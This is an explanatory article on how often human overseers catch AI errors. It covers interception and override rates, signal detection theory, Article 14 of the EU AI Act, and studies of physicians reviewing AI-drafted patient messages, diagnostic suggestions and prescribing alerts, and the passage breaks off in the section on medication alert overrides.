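# How often human overseers catch AI errors before they cause harm

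## What an interception rate is and how it is measured

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, checks what the system produces or does and corrects its errors. For example, a doctor reads a software-drafted message before it goes to the patient, a test driver sits ready to brake in a self-driving car, and a case worker looks at a computed risk score before deciding on somebody's benefits. Organisations that work this way accept that the system will sometimes err, and they rely on the overseer to stop errors before they do harm.

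When a person oversees an AI system, the interception rate is the number of errors the person catches before they cause harm, divided by the total number the system makes. That total is hard to measure because, although corrections leave a record, errors the reviewer misses usually leave none until somebody gets hurt or complains. An organisation can therefore know exactly how many errors its staff caught last year without knowing what share of all errors that was.

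An AI error here is an output or action that is wrong by a standard independent of the overseer, such as a biopsy result or the verdict of a separate panel. If the overseer's own opinion were the standard, every error would count as caught, and the interception rate would be 100 per cent by definition.

### What has to go right

AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, uses a smart insulin pump as an example in its guide to human oversight. The AI proposes the next dose from the patient's blood values, and a doctor approves or adjusts it before the patient injects. Suppose the proposed dose is dangerously high. The doctor can intercept the error only if it is visible, and must then notice it, judge it to be an error and substitute the right dose before the injection.

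Any one of these can fail while the others hold. If a broken sensor gives the system false blood values and the doctor sees only those values, the dose will look right however carefully the doctor checks it. If the true values are on the screen but this is the fortieth approval of the morning, the doctor may not look at them. A doctor who does look and finds the dose odd may still conclude that the system has detected something a human would miss. A doctor may also reject the dose but enter a different wrong one. And a correction that arrives ten minutes after the injection is too late to count as an interception, even if it is right.

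*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and related fields, lists much the same conditions as questions for designers of oversight. Is the right information available? Do overseers detect the relevant cues and interpret them correctly? Are they able to act, and is the action feasible in the situation? The framework includes authority in the ability to act, which the pump example leaves out. A nurse may see the wrong dose and have no permission to change it.

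The chance of an interception is the product of the chances that each link in the chain holds, given that the earlier links held. If each of five links holds 90 per cent of the time, the overseer intercepts 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the errors. A study of one link, such as whether people notice planted errors when they have no time limit and nothing to correct, therefore gives an upper limit on the interception rate under the same conditions.

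### The rates, with one example

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 AI outputs, 50 are wrong. A reviewer changes 100 outputs, including 30 of the wrong ones, and fixes those 30 correctly before they could cause harm. This batch yields five different measures.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | AI errors the overseer notices ÷ all AI errors | at least 60% |
| Interception rate | AI errors stopped or corrected before they take effect ÷ all AI errors | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |
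| Override rate | outputs rejected or changed, right or wrong ÷ all outputs | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| False alarm rate | correct outputs wrongly rejected or changed ÷ all correct outputs | 70 ÷ 950 = 7.4% |
| Residual error | AI errors left after review ÷ all outputs | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% |

The detection rate is "at least" 60 per cent because the reviewer may have noticed some of the other 20 errors and let them go.

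Of the five, the override rate is the one that organisations can read directly from their logs, but it does not show whether review works. Suppose three reviewers each check the same AI's 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and each changes 100. The log shows a 10 per cent override rate for all three, but their interception rates differ. The first picks outputs at random and catches about 5 of the errors, an interception rate of about 10 per cent. The second catches all 50 errors but also spoils 50 correct outputs, an interception rate of 100 per cent. The third changes only correct outputs, an interception rate of zero.

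The reason is visible once the override rate is written out:

override rate = (error rate × interception rate) + (share of correct outputs × false alarm rate)

With the numbers above, the override rate is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.074 = 0.10. An outsider who knows only the override rate cannot work out the interception rate, because the AI's error rate and the share of correct outputs the reviewer changes are also unknown. Knowing the error rate helps a little, since it can set an upper limit on interception. If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong and the reviewer changes 1 per cent of all outputs, the reviewer can have intercepted at most a fifth of the errors. A high override rate does not show that interception is high, because the reviewer may mostly be changing correct outputs.

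Residual error can also mislead, because it counts only the AI's errors and leaves out any the reviewer adds. In the example it fell from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, but the reviewer also changed 70 outputs that were right. If every one of those changes made the output wrong, the batch now has 90 wrong outputs, up from 50 before review. Whether that happens depends on the work. A radiologist can reword a correct report without harm, but deleting a real finding makes it wrong. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat error detection alone as the less demanding standard, and reserve the most demanding one for oversight that also limits the risks humans add.

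### Sensitivity and willingness to object

A reviewer can raise their interception rate just by objecting to more outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates this tendency to object from the skill of telling errors from correct outputs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score checking tasks in a test of how well people work with AI.

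Suppose the reviewer's impression of how wrong each output looks is a number. Correct outputs mostly get low numbers and wrong ones mostly get high numbers, but each group forms a bell curve and the two curves overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold and objects to everything above it. Two quantities describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the basic version of the model, in which both curves have the same width and a d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, or how wrong an output has to look before the reviewer objects.

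Both follow from rates already in the table. Let z turn a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0. Then, taking every change to a wrong output as a catch:

d′ = z(interception rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−1.45) = 1.70

c = −½ × [z(interception rate) + z(false alarm rate)] = 0.60

The positive c means that this reviewer leans towards letting outputs pass. With skill still at 1.70 but a neutral threshold (c = 0), the reviewer would catch about 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly change about 188 of the 950 correct outputs. Catching 45 errors would mean wrongly changing roughly 320 correct outputs. Compared with the reviewer's original threshold, that is 15 more errors caught and about 250 more false alarms, with no improvement in the ability to tell right from wrong.

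This is why an interception rate without a false alarm rate beside it is hard to interpret. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the point about accuracy scores: a judge's score can move because the judge sees the difference better or because the judge has become more suspicious, and a designer would respond to these in opposite ways. The usual measures of accuracy and of agreement with the AI hide such shifts, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also argues. (Readers who go to the literature should check which way the signs run. In *Beyond Accuracy* a negative c marks someone inclined to reject the output, and in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) someone inclined to accept it.)

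The best threshold depends on how common errors are, how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm, and whether the person or the AI is the better judge, so it is not always the lowest one. *Beyond AI advice* finds that a tendency to accept the AI's advice improves the joint result when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can harm it when the person is more accurate. A low interception rate may therefore be reasonable for a spelling checker but unacceptable for an insulin pump.

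Signal detection theory has limits. A single d′ averages over obvious and subtle errors, and reviewers' impressions of wrongness may not follow bell curves of equal width, as the measure assumes. The theory also covers only noticing and judging errors, so whether reviewers correct them properly and in time must be counted separately.

### Finding the denominator

The discussion so far has assumed that the total number of errors, 50, is known. In practice, someone has to find them, and the errors that go uncounted are mostly the ones the overseer let through, so an incomplete count tends to overstate the interception rate. Researchers have four ways to address this problem.

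Researchers can plant the errors themselves, as most of the medical studies with a clear denominator do. AESIA recommends building a "forced error" mode into high-risk systems for the same purpose. For example, a pump is set to propose a wrong dose, and the doctor must spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The agency would allow this only in test environments, because false outputs in live use could lead to real mistakes. Seeding gives an exact denominator, but the test setting biases the rate. Participants tend to know they are being tested. Seeded errors are also usually more frequent than natural ones, because at one error in twenty a reviewer would have to read 1,000 outputs to see 50 errors, and few experiments last that long. Both factors make reviewers more attentive, so seeded rates are probably higher than those in normal use. Seeding can also lower the rate if the researchers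 plant subtler mistakes than the system makes. Small samples make the rate imprecise. A reviewer who catches 6 of 10 seeded errors has an observed rate of 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 26 to 88 per cent.

Researchers can also study real failures after they happen. Suppose a faulty update corrupts a hospital's software for a week. Engineers later work out which outputs were wrong, and the records show what the staff did with each. The errors were real, and the staff did not think they were being tested. But this method favours conspicuous faults, because a fault that no one discovers is never counted. The errors also come in batches of the same kind. Five hundred wrong outputs from one bug are closer to one observation than to five hundred, since the first colleague to spot the pattern will warn the rest.

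Counterfactual replay takes the moments when a human intervened and simulates what the system would have done without the intervention. Waymo, the self-driving car company, has used it for cases where its test drivers took the wheel. In the worked example, replay would sort the reviewer's 100 changes into 30 that mattered and 70 that did not. It cannot find the 20 errors that the reviewer missed, because there was no intervention to replay. An investigator has to count those from crashes or other visible failures, which leaves out any missed error that by luck caused no harm. The sorting also depends on how the simulator models other road users, and the company that built the car may well have built the simulator.

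The remaining method is to review decisions afterwards, through audits or appeals. Much of the evidence about content moderation comes from appeals, which cover only the decisions that someone contests. Suppose the people affected by 5 of the 20 missed errors appeal and win, while those affected by the other 15 never find out or don't bother to appeal. The record then shows 35 errors, 30 of them caught by the reviewer, which gives an interception rate of 86 per cent when the true rate is 60 per cent. Appeals also rarely reveal errors that favour the person affected, since hardly anyone contests a benefit paid by mistake.

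A random audit of the outputs that passed review avoids this and is in principle the best of the designs for everyday work, but it has to be large. In the example, 900 outputs passed unchanged, with 20 errors among them, so an audit of 100 would find about two. Finding one would put the estimated interception rate at 77 per cent, and finding four would put it at 45. Roughly one audit in eleven would find none, which would put the rate at 100 per cent. The auditor also has to judge better than the reviewer did, which is doubtful if the auditor sees the same AI output on the same screen.

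### Automation bias and the level of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to overlook what it omits, without enough independent checking. In signal detection terms, it can lower reviewers' sensitivity if they stop looking closely, or raise their threshold for flagging an error if they look but defer to the machine.

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does by itself, from offering information to acting unless someone stops it. It most directly affects when a person can review an action. AESIA distinguishes a "human in the loop", who validates each action before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them, and it usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses. A reviewer on the loop may detect nearly every error without intercepting any, because reversing an action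 that has already taken effect counts as a repair.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the system's output.

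An overseer can have all of these abilities and still miss the error. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) interprets the powers to override and to stop as requiring causal power over the system and the self-control to use it. These are conditions for an interception, but they are not evidence that one takes place. Awareness is an even weaker sign of interception. Peh and colleagues remark that knowing that language models make things up is different from catching a fabrication in one's own work under time pressure.

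Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no interception rate, detection rate or limit on residual error. Its only numerical requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. If each person would stop 60 per cent of false matches and they judged independently, together they would stop 84 per cent. They may stop far fewer if both look at the same image with the same machine verdict beside it.

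The requirement therefore depends mostly on the meaning of "effective", which the article does not define. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, takes it to mean involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which can at least be measured. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways an inspector might check. One is a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. The other is to put overseers in front of the system for a set time and see whether they detect bad outputs and override them accurately, which measures the rates defined above. The test is more expensive than the checklist and its result may not carry over to another workplace, but the checklist may not show whether oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn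 that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

DIN, the German standards body, published *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), its edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, on 7 August and took public comments until 7 October. The draft has clauses on the time available to react, testing for automation bias, and keeping the reviewers of biometric matches independent of one another.

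There is time to finish it because the EU has postponed the duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

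## Doctors checking AI-written messages and AI diagnoses

Many patients can write to their doctors through a patient portal, a messaging service attached to the medical record. Staffing has not kept up with the messages, so hospitals have begun using language models to draft replies. More than 100 health systems use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A clinician reads each draft, edits it if needed and sends it, and is normally the last person to see the reply before the patient does.

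### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area to each review and edit AI-generated replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained significant errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one failed to treat the signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in response to a message about a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

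Some of these errors are harder to see than others. A careful reader can find a misspelling in the draft, but a physician has to know the current guidance to spot outdated vaccine advice. The other two drafts were flawed mostly because of what they left out. To catch the omissions, the physician had to reread the patient's message and work out a diagnosis without the draft's help.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* says the researchers examined each physician's edits to see whether the error was gone by the time the message was "sent". Physicians who noticed something odd but let it stand, or who improved a different part of the reply, were counted as missing the error. By this standard, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians "insufficiently addressed" each error, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. The other five to seven,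 or 25 to 35 per cent, corrected it. Five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis case. One of the 20 corrected all four drafts.

PcMED Project also reports that physicians missed an average of 66.6 per cent of the faulty drafts, which would mean they caught a third. The counts for the separate errors imply a slightly lower catch rate, between 27.5 and 32.5 per cent, but the difference is too small to matter here.

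Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent a given faulty draft without any edits. Since 13 to 15 missed the error, between four and eight physicians edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits would have found them on more than half of the faulty drafts and might have concluded that the review was effective.

With only 20 physicians, the estimates are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 9 to 49 per cent for an error that five physicians corrected, and from 15 to 59 per cent for one that seven corrected. The sample is therefore too small to rank the four errors by difficulty, but the results make an interception rate of 80 per cent very unlikely for errors like these under these conditions. Testing more physicians would narrow the intervals but would not show whether the results hold for other errors. The researchers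 chose these four, and a different four might have given a much higher or lower rate.

After the exercise, 75 per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance. Yet 19 of the 20 had sent at least one uncorrected error, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe. An overseer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they caught the errors. The researchers suggest that the error-free drafts contributed to the misses, because people pay less attention when most of what they check is fine.

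### How many drafts are dangerous

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024) examined how often a model writes a dangerous reply by itself, which studies with planted errors cannot measure. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, created 100 scenarios in which a cancer patient asks a question, and an oncologist edited them for realism. GPT-4 also drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists in Boston first answered the questions in their own words and later edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. Each physician handled 26 scenarios, which gave 156 assessments of the 100 drafts.

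In 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1 per cent) the physician judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6 per cent) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was, and fewer got the medical facts wrong.

The physicians who edited the drafts also produced the 7.1 per cent figure, so it counts only the dangers they noticed and cannot serve as the denominator of an interception rate. If 7.1 per cent of drafts are dangerous and reviewers miss 65 to 75 per cent of those, as they did in the simulation, about 5 per cent of the drafts that clinicians send would still be dangerous. This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because it combines cancer questions with primary care questions and natural errors with planted ones.

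The edited replies in the Boston study also stayed close to the drafts. The oncologists' own answers averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited versions 160. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to what the same doctors had written unaided. This matters because the drafts told patients to come in for an examination less often than the doctors' own answers did. The doctors also agreed with one another more when they had a draft, with agreement rising from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen, Guevara and colleagues suspect that doctors were adopting the model's assessment of the case instead of using the draft to help phrase their own. If the shared assessment is wrong, a second doctor with the same draft is less likely to notice, though the agreement does not show that it was wrong.

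### Most drafts go unused

The figure of one dangerous reply in twenty applies only to drafts that clinicians choose to send, and they don't use most drafts. At NYU Langone Health in New York, researchers followed more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians clicked "Start with Draft" in 19.4 per cent of the cases where the system showed a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), the paper on the 75 professionals involved, reports that use rose from 12 to 20 per cent as the hospital refined its instructions to the model.

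Other hospitals have seen similar results. In *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) list one live pilot with 12 per cent use and another with 17.5 per cent, which rose to 35.8 per cent in a follow-up that included nurses. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) found mean use of 20 per cent in their pilot, reported in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*.

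The share of AI drafts that go unused is an override rate, like the share of drug alerts that doctors dismiss, and doesn't measure how often clinicians catch errors. A clinician who ignores a wrong draft and writes a fresh reply does keep the error from reaching the patient, but clinicians ignore drafts for many other reasons. The NYU system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80 per cent that got no reply. Clinicians there also preferred short, informative drafts, so a correct but long-winded one might go unused.

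Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used a language model to search 1,570 real drafts from Stanford for errors, then compared the drafts that clinicians used with those they discarded. The 132 used drafts contained an average of 0.27 errors each (36 in total), compared with 0.69 (989 in total) for the 1,438 discarded drafts.

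By this count, 96 per cent of the errors were in drafts that clinicians threw away. That figure greatly overstates how well they screened out errors, because they threw away 92 per cent of all the drafts and would have avoided about 92 per cent of the errors by choosing at random. They still chose better than chance, since the 132 drafts they kept contained 36 errors, 58 per cent fewer than the 86 or so expected in 132 drafts picked at random.

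The errors doctors avoided were mostly conspicuous: replies that did not answer the question, the wrong patient's data, and the wrong name in the greeting. Some subtler clinical errors, such as failing to send the patient for urgent care, were relatively more common in the drafts they used. This matches the errors doctors missed in the simulation, but the evidence is weak. The difference for missed urgent care was 1.1 percentage points, which amounts to one or two cases given the 36 errors in the used drafts.

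The automatic judge is another weakness. When a physician checked 100 of the messages, the judge's list of errors matched the physician's in only half of them. The physician found errors in 57 drafts and the judge in 36. The judge also read the drafts, not the replies that went out, so clinicians may have corrected some of the errors it found before sending. However, the Stanford data suggest that the simulation did not have an unusually high share of faulty drafts. Four of the simulation's 18 drafts (22 per cent) were faulty, and the Stanford judge found errors in 20 per cent of real drafts, although many of those errors were minor.

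### What a careful check costs

One reason for the low use of drafts, and perhaps for the missed errors, is that proper editing takes about as long as writing. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, drew on 146,000 real exchanges between patients and clinicians and compared model drafts with clinicians' own replies to a sample of the messages. With minimal instructions, the smaller models that a hospital can run on its own computers covered only 26 to 31 per cent of what the clinician wanted to say, and about nine-tenths of what they wrote would have needed deleting. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) says that physicians may therefore spend longer editing a reply than they would writing it. The study counted all differences from a clinician's reply, whether or not they were errors, so it shows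 how much editing the drafts need but not how often clinicians catch the errors in them.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) timed nine eye surgeons in India as they answered common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes starting from drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Answers took an average of 52 seconds from scratch and 28 seconds with a draft. But the surgeons edited only 34 of the 144 drafts, taking an average of 50 seconds each, and sent the rest unchanged after about 21 seconds. Nearly all the time saved came from drafts that the surgeons read and left alone, so a hospital that introduces drafts to save time is relying on its doctors to make few changes.

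The surgeons caught some mistakes. When asked whether a needle goes into the eye during the operation, the model answered no, and one surgeon changed this to yes. They also let through advice that they disagreed with. One draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair. The surgeon would have said two weeks, but he left it because it was "not completely wrong". In signal detection terms, he noticed the discrepancy, but it fell below his threshold for making a correction.

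Even so, the answers that began as AI drafts were safer than the ones the surgeons wrote from scratch. Other surgeons in the group rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and harm without knowing how each had been written. They rarely rated an answer as harmful, but they did so 14 times for answers written from scratch and 7 times for edited drafts. The answers written from scratch were also much shorter and left more out. An overseer can therefore miss many of an AI's errors and still send better messages than before, if the AI makes fewer errors than the overseer would have made alone. The interception rate measures how many of the AI's errors the overseer catches, but finding out whether patients are better off requires a comparison with doctors working without AI.

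### Wrong suggestions on scans

In diagnosis, researchers have mostly measured how doctors' accuracy changes when the AI is wrong. The best-known experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives its design and results. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The suggested category was always right for the first ten mammograms, to build the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

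Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7 per cent of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

The suggestion was wrong in each of the 12 altered cases, so a reader who chose the right category had intercepted an error. The interception rate is therefore the readers' accuracy in those cases, about 20, 25 and 45 per cent for the three groups. The fall in accuracy, 60 percentage points for the inexperienced readers, is a different measure because it also depends on how well they performed with good advice.

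This conversion counts it as a miss when a reader rejected the AI's suggestion but chose a different wrong category, so readers may have detected more errors than they intercepted. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee doctors reading breast images, counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This separates doctors who followed the AI from those who made a different error.

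A smaller study shows that readers can miss many AI errors even when the AI doesn't make them less accurate. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI markings and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers correctly rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marking. Very experienced readers were correct in 19 of 30 readings both times. They therefore caught 63 per cent of the false findings and rated the other 11 as at least somewhat suspicious. These images were difficult to read even without the AI.

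### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give a doctor a fluent written argument for a diagnosis, not just a category or a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, that tested how errors in a model's advice affect doctors' diagnoses. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. The 22 physicians in the control group received error-free recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

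Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The control group averaged 84.9 per cent and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The control group's first-choice diagnoses scored 90.5 per cent for accuracy and the other group's scored 76.1 per cent, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

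These averages hide part of the effect, because half of the cases in the flawed group came with sound advice. An interception rate has to cover only the other half. Suppose the physicians did as well as the control group on the three unaltered cases. Then:

76.1 = ½ × 90.5 + ½ × (accuracy on the altered cases)

This gives 61.7 per cent for the altered cases. The adjusted difference gives 53.9 per cent (90.5 − 2 × 18.3). So the physicians reached the right diagnosis in roughly 54 to 62 per cent of the cases where the available advice was wrong.

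Even this is probably too high an interception rate. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the rest never saw the errors they were supposed to catch. If those who did not consult it were right as often as the control group, then those who did were right in roughly 38 to 49 per cent of the altered cases. If those who did not consult it did worse than the control group, the rate for those who did was higher. The assumption about the unaltered cases could also fail, since a doctor who catches one bad recommendation may start to doubt the good ones. The estimate is rough, but clearly well short of full interception.

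| Readers | Correct in the comparison condition | Correct when the AI was wrong (interception rate) | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 79.7% (AI right) | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% (AI right) | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% (AI right) | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Brain scans, inexperienced | 63.3% (no AI) | 23.3% | 40.0 |
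| Brain scans, moderately experienced | 60.0% (no AI) | 46.7% | 13.3 |
| Brain scans, very experienced | 63.3% (no AI) | 63.3% | 0 |
| Written cases, AI-trained physicians | 90.5% (AI right) | about 54–62% (estimate) | about 29–37 |

The meaning of a fall in accuracy also depends on the comparison condition. The mammography experiment and the Pakistani trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so some of the fall is the loss of useful help. A doctor who ignored the AI might also score below 90.5 per cent. To show that wrong advice makes doctors less accurate than they would be on their own, researchers need a group without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation of this kind with 223 health professionals, in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy to significantly below the participants' baseline.

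The Pakistani trial also cannot show whether training helps, because every participant had received it. It does show that a large automation bias effect remained after 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. This is relevant to the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias, because these physicians had more reason than most to be aware of it.

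Most of this research uses written cases, which present all the facts at once. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from 2026, was closer to ordinary practice because the AI made its suggestions during the consultation, while the physicians were still asking questions and forming their first ideas. The experiment also found a sign of overreliance, and timing may be part of the reason. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that researchers there found clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before making up their own minds. A drafted reply to a patient has the same drawback, since it is usually on the screen before the doctor has thought about an answer.

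### Whether doctors do better with real patients

Two differences between these simulations and real practice suggest that the true interception rate is higher than the simulated one. The patients were invented, so participants could skim without putting anyone at risk. A family doctor may also have known a real patient for ten years and would notice if a draft mentioned a medicine she had never taken. Real patients can catch errors too, by writing back when a reply makes no sense or going to the clinic when they get worse, but this does not affect the interception rate because the doctor has already missed the error. The true rate could also be lower than the simulated one, because a working doctor has more messages and interruptions than a study volunteer, and no researcher watching.

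Evidence from live use gives the objection some support. In the simulation, 35 to 45 per cent of the physicians sent a given faulty draft unedited. In the live pilot with 17.5 per cent use, clinicians used 2.6 per cent of the drafts with minimal or no edits, according to Hu and colleagues. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) also reports low adoption in live pilots and a nearly universal need for edits before sending. Part of this gap arises because physicians in the simulation were given a draft to edit, while clinicians using a real inbox could ignore it. But the gap also suggests that clinicians are choosier with real patients than the simulation implies.

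The evidence on clinical notes is more mixed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers notes that software wrote by listening to real visits. Among the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 15 per cent of the notes unchanged. The average change per physician ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent of the words. Some physicians who changed little may have received better notes, and others may have read less carefully, but there is no way to tell without an independent count of errors in the notes.

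*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. That is a catch rate of 83 per cent, but for a single error, and the confidence interval runs from 36 per cent to nearly 100. The audit also found six omissions. When the physicians wrote notes on the same cases by hand, they left out the same items 58 per cent of the time, so these were probably details that few doctors would consider important.

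*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that looked for AI influence in real consultations. Some patients used a chatbot called PreA before a specialist appointment and others did not. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling the two groups apart from the physicians' notes, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt what the model had written.

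This is good evidence that physicians did not copy the AI's suggestions wholesale. But we can learn little from it about how often they catch errors, because nobody had planted any and the test was for a systematic difference across many notes. If a physician accepted one wrong suggestion in fifty, the notes as a whole would look almost the same.

Stanford already has the records needed for a better test. Its archive holds 146,681 exchanges, each with the patient's message, the AI's draft and the reply the clinician sent. If clinicians used drafts at the rate found in the smaller sample, about 12,000 of those replies began as AI drafts. An independent panel could mark the errors in a random selection of the used drafts, then check which errors remained in the replies. This would measure how often clinicians catch naturally occurring errors when they are writing to their own patients and don't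 know that anyone will check.

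## Prescribing software and the alerts clinicians override

Hospitals had software that checked prescriptions long before language models began drafting messages. When a clinician orders a medicine, the program compares the order with the patient's record, including other medicines, allergies, age, kidney function and diagnoses. If the order matches a rule, the program shows a warning, for example that two drugs together can disturb the heart's rhythm. The clinician then changes the order or overrides the warning, sometimes after giving a reason. The rules usually come from a commercial drug database, and each hospital chooses which to switch on. Some newer products use machine learning.

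Prescribing software makes two kinds of error. It can warn needlessly, such as by flagging a painkiller the patient has taken safely for years, or it can fail to warn about a dangerous order. The clinician has to dismiss the needless alerts and notice the unflagged dangers. Overriding a needless alert therefore counts as an interception. Overriding a correct alert counts towards the clinician's false alarm rate, although alert researchers often use "false alarm" to mean the needless alert itself.

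### What a 90 per cent override rate can mean

Poly, Islam and colleagues (*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of how often clinicians override medication alerts. Override rates ranged from about 46 to 96 per cent and were 80 per cent or higher in twelve studies. HealthExec's *Study* describes one of the larger datasets, from Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues. Two million medication orders set off 157,483 alerts, and clinicians overrode 82,889 of them, or 53 per cent. In England, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, 2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards override 69 per cent of 199 alerts.

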